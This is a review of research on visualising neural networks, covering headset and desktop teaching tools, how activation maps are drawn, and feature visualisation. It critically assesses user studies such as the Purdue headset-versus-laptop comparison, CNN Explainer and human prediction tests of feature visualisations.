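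Kotlarek, Kwon and colleagues (2020) compared an immersive display with a flat desktop one in *A Study of Mental Maps in Immersive Network Visualization*. People interpreted a graph's structure more accurately in the immersive version, especially when the graph was large, but did better with the flat version on tasks that relied on spatial memory. Depth may therefore help a viewer see how groups of units connect, though a flat page where each unit has a fixed place may be better for returning to the same unit repeatedly.

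### What depth costs

In a three-dimensional scene, near objects hide far ones, so the viewer has to move to see everything. A viewer can compare two feature maps on a flat page at a glance, but in a scene the maps may be on opposite sides of the viewer, who has to remember one while turning to the other.

Perspective distorts comparisons of size. An object's apparent width is roughly its real width divided by its distance, so a tile four metres away looks a quarter as wide as an identical tile one metre away and covers a sixteenth of the area. If a tool shows activation as the height of a bar, a bar four metres away must be four times as tall as one a metre away to look equal. Colour and brightness avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them for activations, although distant tiles lose detail when the graphics card averages their pixels.

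Stereo depth also weakens quickly with distance. For eyes 6.3 centimetres apart, the difference between the two eyes' views of objects at distances d₁ and d₂ is approximately

0.063 × (1/d₁ − 1/d₂) radians,

with distances in metres. Two panels at 1.0 and 1.1 metres differ by about 20 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), or eight pixels on a Quest 3. At 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the difference is 1.3 arcminutes, about half a pixel. The gap between the panels is still ten centimetres, but the headset can hardly show it through stereo. Gu and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for designers. A small scene close to the learner has strong depth cues but no room for the many lines between two fully connected layers. In a large scene the lines have room, but the depth cues are weaker.

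Resolution limits what each tile can show. A map of 112 by 112 neurons needs 112 pixels on each side to give every neuron its own pixel. Those pixels span about 1.9 degrees of the visual field on the laptop and 4.5 degrees in the headset, so the map covers almost six times the area there. The headset has more room in total but shows less detail in any one direction. Ware and Mitchell got their best results with a very sharp display, so current headsets may not match them.

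Showing the real room reduces the risk of sickness and lets learners see their desk and instructor, but it can also confuse their sense of depth. If the desk stands against a wall half a metre away, a larger visualisation appears to extend behind the wall while still covering it. Gu and colleagues also chose to seat the learner for comfort, although this leaves little scope for moving the viewpoint except by turning or leaning. The motion cue that Ware and Franck found so helpful comes from shifting position, and turning the head on the spot produces very little of it, though it does bring other layers into view.

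### The first user studies

Early headset users gave mostly favourable reports, but the studies' designs could not show whether depth or the headset was responsible. Meissler and colleagues' virtual room at the German Aerospace Center shows one layer's filters and maps on the wall. They tested it with 14 people who worked in computer science, most of whom had little or no knowledge of convolutional networks. The participants read an introductory text, used the room, and rated their experience and their own knowledge on seven-point scales.

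The participants said their knowledge had improved. Meissler and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time participants had spent on the topic could explain this, but they also write that the result "definitely shows" that virtual reality does not distract people from learning. Self-ratings from one group cannot establish that, and the participants were not tested or given a desktop version for comparison. Half of them said that the headset shut out distractions. Seven could imagine the visualisation as a two- or three-dimensional desktop application, which suggests that much of the appeal lay in the content rather than the headset.

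Inkarbekov and colleagues summarise a test of the later Aerospace Center prototype by Queck and colleagues, in which five participants thought aloud as they used it. The participants found the environment intuitive, but some had trouble seeing how the input layer related to the feature maps, and the pooling layers did not stand out from the maps. Five people are enough to reveal such faults, so criticism from a small study can be more useful than praise. A beginner who can't tell a pooling layer from a feature map has missed a basic step of the calculation.

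Bellgardt and colleagues adapted their headset drawing of neurons and connections to a problem in machine-learning research and asked experts to review it. The experts considered it helpful, which is of some interest because researchers rarely use such diagrams outside teaching. Inkarbekov and colleagues take this as support for the idea that these drawings can improve experts' workflow. Testing that idea would require measuring the work itself, such as how long experts take to find a fault in a network with and without the tool.

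The review by Inkarbekov and colleagues shows how limited the evidence was by January 2023, when they last searched. They started with 940 records, read 25 papers in full and kept 18. Their criteria required empirical data but accepted case studies, so a paper could qualify without any test on users. They say that virtual reality "has proven effective" for understanding deep networks, and cite the 14-person and five-person studies among their evidence. That claim is too strong, but their call for more comparative studies is more reasonable.

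### A headset against a laptop

In 2024, the Purdue team taught the same lesson on neural networks and digit recognition to 29 people with a headset and 27 with a laptop (Magana, Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues, 2025). The headset group used ACHIEVE, with its arc of panels and a virtual laser pointer. The laptop group used a mouse and two-dimensional graphics. Magana and colleagues describe the network as fully connected, although other papers from the project describe a convolutional one.

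Participants answered five questions on a tablet before the lesson, six multiple-choice questions during it, and questionnaires about the system afterwards. Gu, Zhang and colleagues later analysed how the same participants had moved (*Spatial Exploration Behavior in XR Learning*).

| Measure | Headset | Laptop | Difference reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the lesson, of 5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | Not significant |
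| Correct during the lesson, of 6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | Comparable |
| Session time | 724 s | 579 s | Longer with headset |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 60.1 | 57.9 | Not significant |
| Overall satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | Higher with headset |
| Would recommend it, 0 to 10 | 7.9 | 6.5 | Higher with headset |
| Pointer or cursor travel | 132.5 m | 9.5 m | Longer with headset |
| Clicks | 118 | 92 | Not significant |

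#### Learning

The headset group did not score higher on the lesson questions. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the headset's effect of about −0.7 to +0.3 questions out of six. This result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit or a moderate loss is still possible. Magana and colleagues had calculated that they needed 32 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect. Detecting a small effect would take nearly 400 people per group, by the usual formula.

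Scores also varied more with the headset. Three people in that group answered only one or two questions correctly, while nobody with a laptop scored below three. Magana and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar equipment took attention away from the lesson, since just over half of the headset group had never used extended reality. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A future study could test it by giving people several practice sessions first.

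The laptop group also had a higher share of graduate students (63%, against 31% in the headset group), which may have favoured the laptop. The two groups scored similarly before the lesson, which makes this less worrying, but those scores are only a rough check because each person received five questions drawn at random from a list of 14. These questions also covered different material from the lesson questions, so the difference between a person's two scores doesn't measure how much they learned.

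The conference version of the study presents the results more favourably. In the abstract of *Exploring Extended Reality (XR) in Teaching AI*, Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the technology increases motivation and "may thus improve learning", but they do not mention the similar test scores. The abstract of the longer paper states that greater engagement did not lead to better results.

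#### Usability and satisfaction

Headset users were more satisfied overall and more willing to recommend the system. They also rated ease of use and visual quality somewhat higher, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Neither version did well on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire on which 68 is about average. The headset score may also be wrong. In the table of individual answers, the standard errors in the headset column fit a sample of 56, not 29, and the differences between groups reported later make sense only if that column includes all participants. If so, the headset group's true score was probably about 62, still below average.

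Magana and colleagues tested these differences with one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the headset. On the item about how easy the system is to learn, the laptop group scored 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. The one-sided test gives a p-value of 1.0 for this difference, but a two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value below 0.01. The headset group, however, felt clearly more confident using the system.

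Magana and colleagues also report greater immersion with the headset, but only the headset group answered the immersion questionnaire, so the study has no laptop scores to compare. A laptop is unlikely to feel more immersive, though.

#### Engagement and exploration

Magana and colleagues measure engagement by session time. The headset group spent 25% longer on the lesson, which could mean that they were more interested or that the controls slowed them down. Some of the difference may also come from the people rather than the device, since the headset group was already slower before the lesson. When everyone answered questions on the same kind of tablet, that group took 69 seconds and the laptop group took 33.

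The headset group's pointer travelled 14 times as far as the laptop group's cursor. The headset users' heads moved an average of 22.5 metres and turned through 9,818 degrees, about 27 full rotations, in a session of about 12 minutes. Gu and colleagues take this movement as a sign of active engagement with a much larger display.

Most of the difference in pointer travel may simply reflect the size of the display. If the panels stood one metre away, an arc of 240 degrees would be 4.2 metres long, about 12 times the width of a laptop screen. A pointer that crossed each display equally often would therefore travel about 12 times as far in the headset. Likewise, nobody can see 240 degrees at once, so the layout itself requires some of the head turning. The number of clicks, which does not depend on the size of the display, did not differ significantly.

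People explored the network in very different ways. Pointer travel in the headset group ranged from about 70 metres to over 250. Some people kept returning to earlier parts of the network, while others went through the lesson in order without going back. Gu and colleagues hope teachers can use such patterns to spot struggling students without stopping for a quiz. They have not yet tested whether the patterns relate to quiz scores, and they recognise that a confused learner may move as much as a curious one.

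Some headset users complained of physical discomfort, but all 29 finished, and Gu and colleagues considered the average score on a sickness questionnaire acceptable.

The Purdue comparison can't isolate the effect of the third dimension, because the groups also differed in device, display size, controls and layout. Magana and colleagues note that a larger monitor might have given the desktop group some of the headset's benefits. An experimenter could test the effect of depth by giving everyone the same headset and showing half of them a flat version of the same panels on a virtual screen of the same size.

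### Seven teaching tools compared

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) tested a wider range of tools, all in ordinary web browsers. Their own tool, NeuroViz, shows a network being trained. Green pulses show activations moving forwards, red pulses show error signals moving backwards, and the weights change when an error signal arrives. It handles only fully connected networks, so it cannot show how a filter moves over an image.

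The 31 participants were graduate students who already knew the basics of neural networks. They explored seven tools for five to seven minutes each and then rated usability, mental workload and trust. NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100, followed by TensorFlow Playground, a popular tool for experimenting with small networks, at 78. CNN Explainer, the browser tool for convolutional networks, scored 65. Netron scored lowest at 60, but it only displays a network's architecture and is not designed to teach how training works.

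The difference between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground was not significant. For the other comparisons, Sharma and Rawassizadeh were stricter than necessary because they corrected twice for making six comparisons, multiplying each p-value by six and also dividing the threshold by six. With either correction alone, NeuroViz would have a significant advantage in both usability and workload over every tool except TensorFlow Playground. But the developers ran the study themselves and let participants explore freely, so the results measure first impressions of products with different purposes.

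Two of the tools come close to a comparison of flat and three-dimensional displays. LLM Visualization is a 3D walk through a small language model, and Transformer Explainer covers the same kind of model in flat views. Their average scores were almost identical:

| | LLM Visualization (3D) | Transformer Explainer (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Workload, 1 to 5, lower is better | 2.11 | 2.15 |
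| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 3.89 |

These students did not find the 3D tool noticeably easier or harder to use, but the tools differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that depth makes no difference. Nobody took a test, so we also don't know which tool taught them more. Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, 19 said that the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were. That change may or may not have come with knowledge. Gu and colleagues raise the same concern about their own headset lesson, warning that attractive visualisations can create "illusions of understanding".

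### Predicting what a network will do

To show that a viewer helps people understand a particular network, researchers would have to ask them to predict what that network will do and check their predictions. Satisfaction ratings give some indication of whether people will use a viewer again, but people can like a viewer without learning from it. Quiz questions about ReLU give some indication of its value for teaching. However, a student may know that ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and still have no idea whether the network on display will classify a badly written 3 as an 8.

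None of these studies of network viewers did that, although the Purdue study came close. Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Students' Conceptual Explanations of Neural Networks Enabled by Extended Reality Learning*, break down the headset group's answers to the six lesson questions. Of the 29 participants, 27 correctly answered the questions on what weights represent, what ReLU does to a negative input and what softmax is for. 24 knew why networks use ReLU, but only 12 knew how many input neurons the network had, even though the input layer was part of the scene.

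The sixth question was about this network's behaviour. Participants had to say which of four stored test images, showing 0, 1, 3 and 8, the network classified with the least confidence. They could find the answer by running the images and comparing the outputs, but only five of the 29 got it right. Random guessing would give about seven correct answers. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues analysed only the headset group, so it is unclear whether laptop users did better. But the overall score of 4.2 out of six clearly reflects knowledge of textbook facts more than observation of the network.

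Participants also drew a 3 near the edge of the writing pad and explained how its position might affect the result, then drew a digit that they thought the network would fail to recognise. Some reasoned well. One person drew a 2 with a slanted bottom line and said that the network might mistake it for a 3, a prediction that could be checked against the network's output. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by the kind of reason given, such as messy handwriting or a digit's resemblance to another, but did not count how often the predictions were correct.

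Most of these reasons also have little to do with what a 3D viewer adds. A person could draw a few off-centre digits and see from the ten outputs that the network handles them poorly, without looking at a hidden layer.

A proper test would have to separate these sources of knowledge. One group of participants would see the layers in 3D, another would see them on a flat display, and a third would see only the inputs and outputs. All three would write down their predictions before the network ran. The researchers would choose difficult digits, because anybody who can read numbers would predict an accurate network's answer on clear ones almost every time. If the first two groups predicted no better than the third, seeing the layers in either form would not have helped them predict the network's answers.

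## How activation maps show a layer's response to an image

Visualisation programs for headsets and laptops usually show a convolutional layer as a set of activation maps. Each map shows where in the image a channel responded. It can also show how strongly the channel responded, but only if the colours are chosen carefully.

### From activations to colours

To draw a layer, a program runs the network on an image and takes the grid of activations from each channel. Activations can have any size, while a greyscale pixel has a whole-number brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the program has to rescale them. A common method stretches each map over the full range:

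pixel = 255 × (a − min) / (max − min),

where a is a neuron's activation, and min and max are the smallest and largest activations in that map.

Maps from late layers also need enlarging, since they may have only 7 by 7 neurons. Drawing each neuron as a block of identical pixels produces a crude picture that shows exactly what the network computed. Blending neighbouring values produces a more natural picture, but viewers can mistake the smooth gradients it adds for detail in the network's response.

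Scaling each map separately causes a worse problem. Suppose four neurons in channel A have activations of up to 20, and the matching neurons in channel B have activations a thousand times smaller.

| | Activations | Pixels, each map scaled separately | Pixels, shared scale from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 0, 5, 10, 20 | 0, 64, 128, 255 | 0, 64, 128, 255 |
| Channel B | 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0, 64, 128, 255 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

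With separate scales, the two pictures are identical, and a viewer would conclude that both channels responded strongly.

*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, includes code that draws all 1,472 activation maps a small cat-or-dog classifier produces for one photo of a cat. For each map, the code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by 64 and adds 128. This rescaling hides how strong a map's activations are compared with those in other maps. Multiplying every activation in a map by 1,000 would not change its picture. The code also cuts off results above 255, so all activations more than about two standard deviations above the map's mean look the same.

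Even an activation of zero has no fixed colour. In a 7 by 7 map with one active neuron, the other 48 have a brightness of about 119, near the middle of the range. In a map with no active neurons, every neuron has a brightness of 0.

### Making maps comparable

The simplest remedy is to use one scale for all the maps in a layer. In the example, channel B then turns black, which shows that its response was weak but hides where it responded. The location may still matter, because the next layer could multiply B's activations by a large weight. One scale for the whole network is even harder to choose, since typical activations can differ greatly between layers. CNN Explainer, the browser tool by Wang and colleagues, has a menu that lets the user change the range of the colour scale for different groups of layers.

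Maps from before the ReLU step also contain negative numbers, and scaling each map separately can give zero a different brightness in each one. Zero has a brightness of 64 out of 255 in a map that runs from −5 to 15, but 191 in a map that runs from −15 to 5. Signed colour scales avoid this by reserving one colour for zero. CNN Explainer uses white for zero, with red and blue on either side. DeepVisionVR, a headset program, shows zero as black, negative activations as blue and positive ones as white.

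Even with a fixed colour for zero, an activation map does not show how large the other values are. Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz (2022) present DeepVisionVR in *A walk in the black-box* and acknowledge that its maps give no absolute values. They therefore place a histogram of the layer's activations to the left of each panel.

The histogram shows the layer's true range, but it combines all the channels, so the viewer can't tell which map contains the largest values. Printing each map's maximum beneath it would solve this and take little space.

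### ConvNetJS and the Deep Visualization Toolbox

ConvNetJS, an early browser tool, let users watch a network as it learned. Karpathy describes it in *ConvNetJS* as a JavaScript library that trains networks entirely in the browser, without installation. The entry *convnetjs* in the code catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates the project to January 2014.

Karpathy's page *ConvNetJS MNIST demo* trains a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. The network should reach about 99% accuracy within a few minutes. *ActiVis* (2017), a paper on a later visualisation system, notes that his website displayed each layer's activations. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper on TensorFlow Playground, also credits him with views that change as a network trains.

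To classify a digit, the demo cuts four random 24 by 24 windows from the 28 by 28 image, runs the network on each and averages the probabilities. This makes the final prediction harder to connect to the maps, because it doesn't come from any single set of them.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which shows how a trained network responds to live video. The network is nearly identical to AlexNet. The toolbox displays its fifth convolutional layer as 256 greyscale maps, each 13 by 13 neurons, arranged in arbitrary order in a 16 by 16 grid. The user can select a map to enlarge it.

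The layer with the most activations fills a square 550 pixels wide, so every layer fits on a screen. The first layer of VGG16, arranged the same way, would be 1,792 pixels high, too tall for a full-HD screen, which is 1,080 pixels high.

Yosinski and colleagues argue that this display leaves nothing out, because their network is a single chain and all information must pass through every layer to reach the output. In ResNet-50, however, shortcuts carry data around most of the layers, so a layer's maps contain all the information only where a shortcut rejoins the main path.

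In front of a webcam, users can turn their heads, cover part of an object or bring in a new one, and see which maps change. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel in the fifth layer that responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, although the network had no category for faces. The channel kept responding when a face's size, pose or lighting changed.

Another channel responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine training images that most strongly activated the channel contained flowers, so someone who looked only at those images would have missed this response.

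Middle and late layers also differed in stability on webcam input. When the scene contained none of the network's 1,000 categories, no class had a high probability, but the probabilities kept changing, often only because of camera noise. The two fully connected layers before the output were also unstable. Much of the fifth convolutional layer was steadier, so a steady activation map does not guarantee a stable classification.

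Yosinski and colleagues present these findings as intuitions gained from using the tool, not as measurements. A channel that follows a face is also easier to notice than one with no obvious subject, so memorable examples can make a layer seem more orderly than it is.

Later webcam tools took up the same idea. Kogan's *What Neural Networks See* (2017) offers an app for exploring a network's layers with a camera. A related program, ml4a's *Convnet Viewer*, only lets users step through the maps of each layer, according to its guide. The toolbox's catalogue entry, *Deep Visualization Toolbox* at Ecosyste.ms, shows no code changes between January 2020 and the catalogue's last check in February 2024. Users also have to compile a modified version of the Caffe framework to run the toolbox.

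### Linking a map to its calculation

The toolbox shows that a channel responds, but a beginner may not see how the map is computed. CNN Explainer, from 2020, connects each map to the sum that produced it. Its small network sorts images into ten everyday categories with 70.8% accuracy.

The opening view shows the maps of every layer. When the user clicks on a convolutional map, the tool shows a filter sliding over each incoming map and producing an intermediate map. The network adds these intermediate maps and the bias to produce the map the user clicked on. For example, a neuron might receive 2.0 from one incoming channel, −0.5 from another and 0.3 from a third. With a bias of 0.1, its sum is 1.9, and the intermediate maps show that the first channel contributed the most.

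Another click shows the multiplication, with the numbers from the image patch and the filter. The user can move the patch and watch the sum change. This explains a neuron's activation in terms of the previous layer. To explain it in terms of the image, the user would have to repeat the process for every layer in between.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool with 16 students who wanted to learn about convolutional networks. Seven were doctoral students, seven master's students and two undergraduates. On average, they rated their knowledge of these networks at 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each student had a video call of about 50 minutes with the researchers, beginning with a five-minute introduction to convolutional networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. The students then explored the tool freely with a checklist of features, thinking aloud, and finished with a questionnaire and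 an interview.

Average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. Nine students said they liked moving between the overview and the detailed calculations. Beginners had more trouble getting started. One said there was too much information and that it wasn't clear where to click, and several relied on the accompanying article.

Students rated the animations highest, and many played them repeatedly. But they reported understanding convolution only after they had also read the notes or opened the detailed calculation. Wang and colleagues suggest that an animation mainly helps people check an idea they have already formed, and say that testing this would take a controlled experiment.

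Wang and colleagues conclude that the students gained a better understanding of convolutional networks. The study is only weak evidence for this, because the students took no test and no comparison group learned the same material without the tool. The students also had a live introduction from the developers, which visitors to the website do not get.

Some of the students' own experiments are more informative than the ratings. One student predicted that a picture of a red bell pepper would produce high values in the red input channel, then loaded the picture and saw that it did. Another tried a photo of a pizza with bell peppers. The network gave a high probability to "ladybug", and the student guessed that a red dot was responsible. The maps couldn't confirm this, but the student could have tested the guess by painting over the dot and uploading the photo again.

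### Smooth and scattered maps

Researchers also use activation displays to look for faults in a network. The DeepEyes system (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2017) includes a heat map for finding degenerate filters during training. A filter that never responds to any image would be one example. A single black activation map isn't enough to identify such a filter, because the image may lack the pattern the filter detects.

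Linse and colleagues used DeepVisionVR to look for signs of memorisation, in which a network learns its training images so specifically that it fails on new ones. A network that performs well on new images is said to generalise. To get networks that differed in how well they generalised, the researchers trained one architecture in three ways on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories.

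The network with standard training classified 78% of the test images correctly. A second network, trained with noisy samples, classified 42% correctly, and the third only 1%, about the same as random guessing. In the last layer, the standard network's maps were smooth and selective, while the other two networks' maps were scattered.

Linse and colleagues link poor generalisation to reliance on fine detail and particular arrangements of pixels. They present this as a finding in their abstract, but in their introduction they call it a hypothesis that the study supports. The explanation is plausible, since a network that relies on exact pixel patterns might respond at isolated points rather than across a whole object.

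The maps do not show how well a network generalises, though. Both of the weaker networks had scattered maps, but one was about 40 times as accurate as the other. The colours could also exaggerate the difference, because DeepVisionVR's maps do not show absolute values and a scattered pattern may consist of very weak activations.

The results for a second dataset, of CT scans for detecting COVID-19, weaken the case further. The networks trained with noisy samples were slightly more accurate than the standard ones, at 97% against 96% in one comparison and 99% against 97% in the other. Since noisy training did not make these networks generalise worse, any extra scatter in their maps would suggest that scatter reflects how a network was trained and not how well it generalises.

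The remaining evidence for the visual sign comes from three networks on one dataset. A better test would use many networks with the same kind of training but different accuracies. Researchers could measure scatter as the average difference between neighbouring neurons' activations, divided by the map's standard deviation so that overall strength doesn't matter. They could then check whether scatter predicts accuracy on new images.

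Anyone with labelled test images can measure accuracy directly, so scattered activation maps would be more useful as a clue to why a network fails, or as a warning when labelled images are scarce.

### What a map leaves open

A bright map shows that a channel responded, but not that later layers used the response. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that their network learned to detect faces because faces provide partial information that helps it classify images. This is plausible, since nothing else in training would have produced such a channel. But the face channel could be bright for a particular photo and still have almost no effect on the predicted class.

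Maps also give a poor idea of which pixels caused a response. The part of the image that can affect a neuron, its receptive field, grows with every convolution and pooling step. If neighbouring neurons in one layer are j image pixels apart, a filter of width k in the next layer makes the receptive field (k − 1) × j pixels wider. For AlexNet, this gives the following widths.

| Layer | Filter or pooling width | Distance between neighbouring neurons, in image pixels | Width of receptive field, in image pixels |
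|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Second convolution | 5 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 | 16 | 67 |
| Third convolution | 3 | 16 | 99 |
| Fourth convolution | 3 | 16 | 131 |
| Fifth convolution | 3 | 16 | 163 |

If a program stretches a 13 by 13 map from the fifth layer over the 227 by 227 input image, each neuron covers a square about 17 pixels wide. But a neuron near the centre can depend on a much larger square, called its receptive field, which is 163 pixels wide and takes up about half the area of the image. The receptive fields of adjacent neurons are shifted by only 16 pixels, so they overlap by 90% of their width. In the last layer of ResNet-50, receptive fields are over 400 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image itself.

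Some pixels in a receptive field influence the neuron more than others. After two 3 by 3 convolutions, a neuron's receptive field is 5 by 5. The central pixel can reach the neuron by nine routes and a corner pixel by only one, so the centre often matters more. A pixel's influence also depends on the weights and on which routes ReLU and max pooling block for a given image. An activation map shows only the resulting activations, whereas class heatmaps and other attribution methods are designed to trace these effects.

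ReLU also hides how far a neuron's weighted sum fell below zero. A neuron with a sum of −0.1 and one with a sum of −50 both have an activation of 0, so they look identical on the map. A small change might have been enough to make the first one respond, but the viewer can see this only in the map from before the ReLU step.

An activation map shows where a channel responds, but the viewer might still not know what pattern it detects. A live camera can help narrow this down. If a channel responds to a face, the user can cover the eyes with a hand, then the mouth, and see when the response fades. If it fades only when the eyes are covered, they are probably part of the pattern, although the hand also adds new edges and colours to the image.

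## Pictures and labels that describe what a unit detects

With a live camera, a user can test one guess at a time about what a channel detects. Looking at many images that strongly activate the channel helps the user make a good first guess. A program can find these images in a collection of photographs or generate them. The user still has to work out what the images have in common, so researchers have also written programs that attach a word or phrase to each unit.

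### Photographs that activate a unit most

The simplest program runs the network on a large collection of photographs, records a unit's activation for each one and keeps the photographs with the highest values, often the top nine. For a channel, it can rank the photographs by either the maximum or the mean of the feature map. Suppose photo P gives one neuron in a 10 by 10 map an activation of 10 and the rest 0, while photo Q gives every neuron an activation of 1. P ranks higher by the maximum (10 against 1), but Q ranks higher by the mean (1 against 0.1). The maximum therefore favours small, distinctive objects, while the mean favours textures that fill the picture. The maximum also comes from a single neuron, so the program can crop the photo to that neuron's receptive field.

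A channel's nine top photographs can be hard to interpret, mainly because features often appear together. If all nine show dogs' faces, the channel may respond to eyes, noses, fur or the whole face. The search is also limited to the collection, so a channel that detects a pattern missing from it will still have nine top photographs, which may suggest a different pattern.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

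In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus tried to show which part of a photograph a neuron had responded to. Their program keeps one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse back to the pixels.

Max pooling discards three of the four numbers in each block, so it can't be reversed exactly. The program therefore records where each maximum was. If a block contained 1, 7, 3 and 2, the 7's position receives the returning signal and the other three receive zero. The program then replaces negative values with zero, as ReLU does, and uses the layer's own filters to spread each neuron's signal over the patch it came from, in proportion to the weights. This is close to calculating how the activation would change with each pixel, but the program blocks the signal wherever the returning signal is negative, whereas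 that calculation would block it wherever ReLU had output zero on the way forward.

The result is a mostly grey picture showing the lines and textures that reached the neuron. Zeiler and Fergus put these pictures next to the matching crops from the nine photographs that activated the neuron most strongly, and used them to improve a network much like AlexNet. The first layer had learned very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and the second showed artefacts from the first layer's large stride. Smaller filters and a smaller stride reduced both problems and improved accuracy.

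A projection depends on the photograph as well as the unit, because the recorded positions come from that photograph. These positions preserve much of its layout, so a projection can look like a sharp sketch of an object even if the unit has little to do with that object. Nie, Zhang and Patel concluded in 2018 that this method largely recovers the image and reveals little about the network's decision. They studied projections from class scores, but projections from hidden units use the same recorded positions.

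### Generating an image for a unit

Feature visualisation doesn't need a photograph. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. The step, as given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation and η a small step size. The derivative gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter.

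For a filter in the first layer, the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. The 3 by 3 edge filter has weights of −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so with η = 0.1, each step darkens the left column by 0.1 and brightens the right column by 0.1, which raises the sum by 0.6. The image gradually becomes a picture of the filter. In deeper layers, the derivative depends on the current image, so the program recalculates it at every step. The program may also stop at an image that activates the unit more strongly than similar images do, even if a very different image would activate it more.

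To visualise a whole channel, programs often generate a picture that maximises the mean of the channel's feature map. The picture tends to repeat a pattern, because every neuron in the channel responds to the same thing in a different place.

Without further constraints, the program often produces fine, noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. *SALVE* (2025) counters this with two penalties, so the program looks for the image with the highest value of

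a(x) − λ₁ · ‖x‖² − λ₂ · TV(x).

The first penalty grows with the size of the pixel values. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights.

The program also transforms the image at random before each step. Jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels, suppresses fine patterns. If black and white stripes are one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps them, so a change that helped at one step hurts at the next. With stripes 20 pixels wide, the same shift changes only one pixel in 20. Blurring also suppresses fine patterns, because it turns one-pixel stripes into even grey but leaves wide ones almost intact.

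*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which limits the image more directly. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. MACO fixes the strengths and adjusts only the phases. An image with natural wave strengths still looks like clouds of noise if its phases are random, so the paper's claim that MACO keeps the result within the range of natural images is too strong.

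All these constraints improve the pictures, but they also influence what they show. If a unit responds to one-pixel stripes, jitter and blur will remove the pattern it detects. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also raises the concern that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network.

### Catalogues of units

Looking up one unit at a time is slow, so some tools prepare the pictures in advance. OpenAI's *Microscope*, released in 2020, is a website with visualisations of every significant layer and unit of several well-known vision networks. Its announcement mentions eight networks in the opening and nine in a later paragraph.

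Each unit in Microscope has its own web address. A researcher who claims that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, detects cars can link to its page, and others can check the claim within seconds. The link also identifies which of the several versions of InceptionV1 the researcher means. But Microscope only has pictures for a fixed set of networks, so researchers can't use it to examine networks they have trained themselves.

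The announcement was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with links to Microscope, though the linked pages may not work. The networks and the Lucid library that generated the pictures are open source, so anyone can recreate the catalogue. However, OpenAI warns that visualising whole networks can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

Activation atlases, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in 2019, organise a layer by combinations of channels instead. A layer with 512 channels produces a list of 512 activations at each position in an image. The program collects one list from a random position in each of a million photographs and places the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the lists in each cell and generates an image that produces roughly that average.

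The user sees a map in which, for example, one kind of animal gradually gives way to another. An atlas gives a good overview of a layer and suits the way networks work, since many channels are active at once, but it doesn't show what any one channel does. The average for a cell may also match none of the lists in it, and no flat map can preserve all the distances between points in 512 dimensions.

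### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

Feature visualisations can be tested by asking people to use them to predict how a unit will respond to a new photograph. This is fairer than relying on the people who make the images, who often find them convincing. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on intermediate layers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

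Two later studies built on this design, and a random guess would be correct half the time in all of them.

| Study | Task | Participants | With photographs | With generated images | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Pick the photo that activates the channel | 10 | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Same study, second experiment, same display | Same | 23 | 91% | 72% | – |
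| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* | Pick the covered photo that still activates the channel | 50 crowdworkers per condition | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | Pick the photo that activates the unit, nine networks | Over 1,900 crowdworkers | About 80% | Lower | – |

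In the first experiment, the generated images clearly helped, but the photographs helped more and let people answer almost four seconds faster. Photographs also helped more when participants saw only one example (73% against 64%). Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

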